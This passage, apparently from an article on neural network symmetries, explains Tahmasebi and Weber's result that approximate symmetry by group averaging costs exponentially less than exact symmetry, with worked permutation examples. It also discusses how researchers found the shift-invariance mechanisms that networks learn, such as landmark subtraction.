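All these networks respect their symmetries only approximately. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, prove that there can be a large difference in cost between the approximate and the exact case. They start with a fixed function f and a finite group, and make f more symmetric by averaging it over transformed inputs:

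averaged f(x) = Σ ω(g) f(g⁻¹x), summed over group elements g.

The weights ω(g) add up to 1 and can't depend on x. The cost is the number of group elements with a nonzero weight.

To make a function f exactly symmetric, averaging over the group must remove every part of f that changes under the group. If the class of possible functions is rich enough to involve every irreducible representation (irrep), the average must include all |G| elements of the group with equal weights. Approximate symmetry only requires reducing the average squared asymmetry to a fraction ε of its original value. For any one function, averaging over n randomly sampled elements reduces it to about 1/n of that value. Guaranteeing the reduction for all functions at once adds a factor that is logarithmic in the group's size, and a sample of about (8/3) ln|G|/ε elements is enough.

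For the 3,628,800 permutations of ten objects and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 403 elements. For the 120 permutations of five objects, it comes to 128, more than the whole group, so the theorem gives no saving. The condition on the class of functions also matters. A weighted sum of ten numbers becomes exactly symmetric after averaging over just ten cyclic shifts, because the shifts pair each number with every weight once.

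Tahmasebi and Weber suggest that their result helps explain why approximate symmetry is so common in practice, but it has little bearing on the mechanisms that networks learn. The theorem concerns averaging a fixed function, whereas training can change the function itself. Subtracting a landmark makes a function exactly invariant to infinitely many shifts without any averaging. The theorem does not cover this method, because the amount subtracted depends on the input and the theorem applies only to finite groups. Data augmentation also samples random transformations, but Tahmasebi and Weber leave its analysis to future work.

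### Predictions and discoveries

Mathematicians could have predicted most of the ingredients of these networks. Anything invariant to shifts depends only on relative positions, and polynomials in the coordinates that are invariant to rotations and reflections depend only on inner products. It was also reasonable to guess that a network with one curve detector would have rotated copies of it, with rotated connections, because its images contained curves at every angle.

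The symmetry narrowed the search to a few candidate mechanisms. For shifts, Santos-Escriche and colleagues wrote down three before comparing the attention maps. Researchers still had to inspect the networks to learn that attention settles on a landmark instead of the mean, that the second block masks the remaining effect of scale, and that some families of detectors are incomplete.

We could test the conclusion about shifts by moving only the landmark a distance of 1 while holding the attention weights fixed. If the network subtracts the landmark's position, the relative position of every other point will change by 1. If it subtracts the mean of 1,024 points, those positions will change by only about 0.001. If it relies on neighbours, only points near the landmark will be affected.
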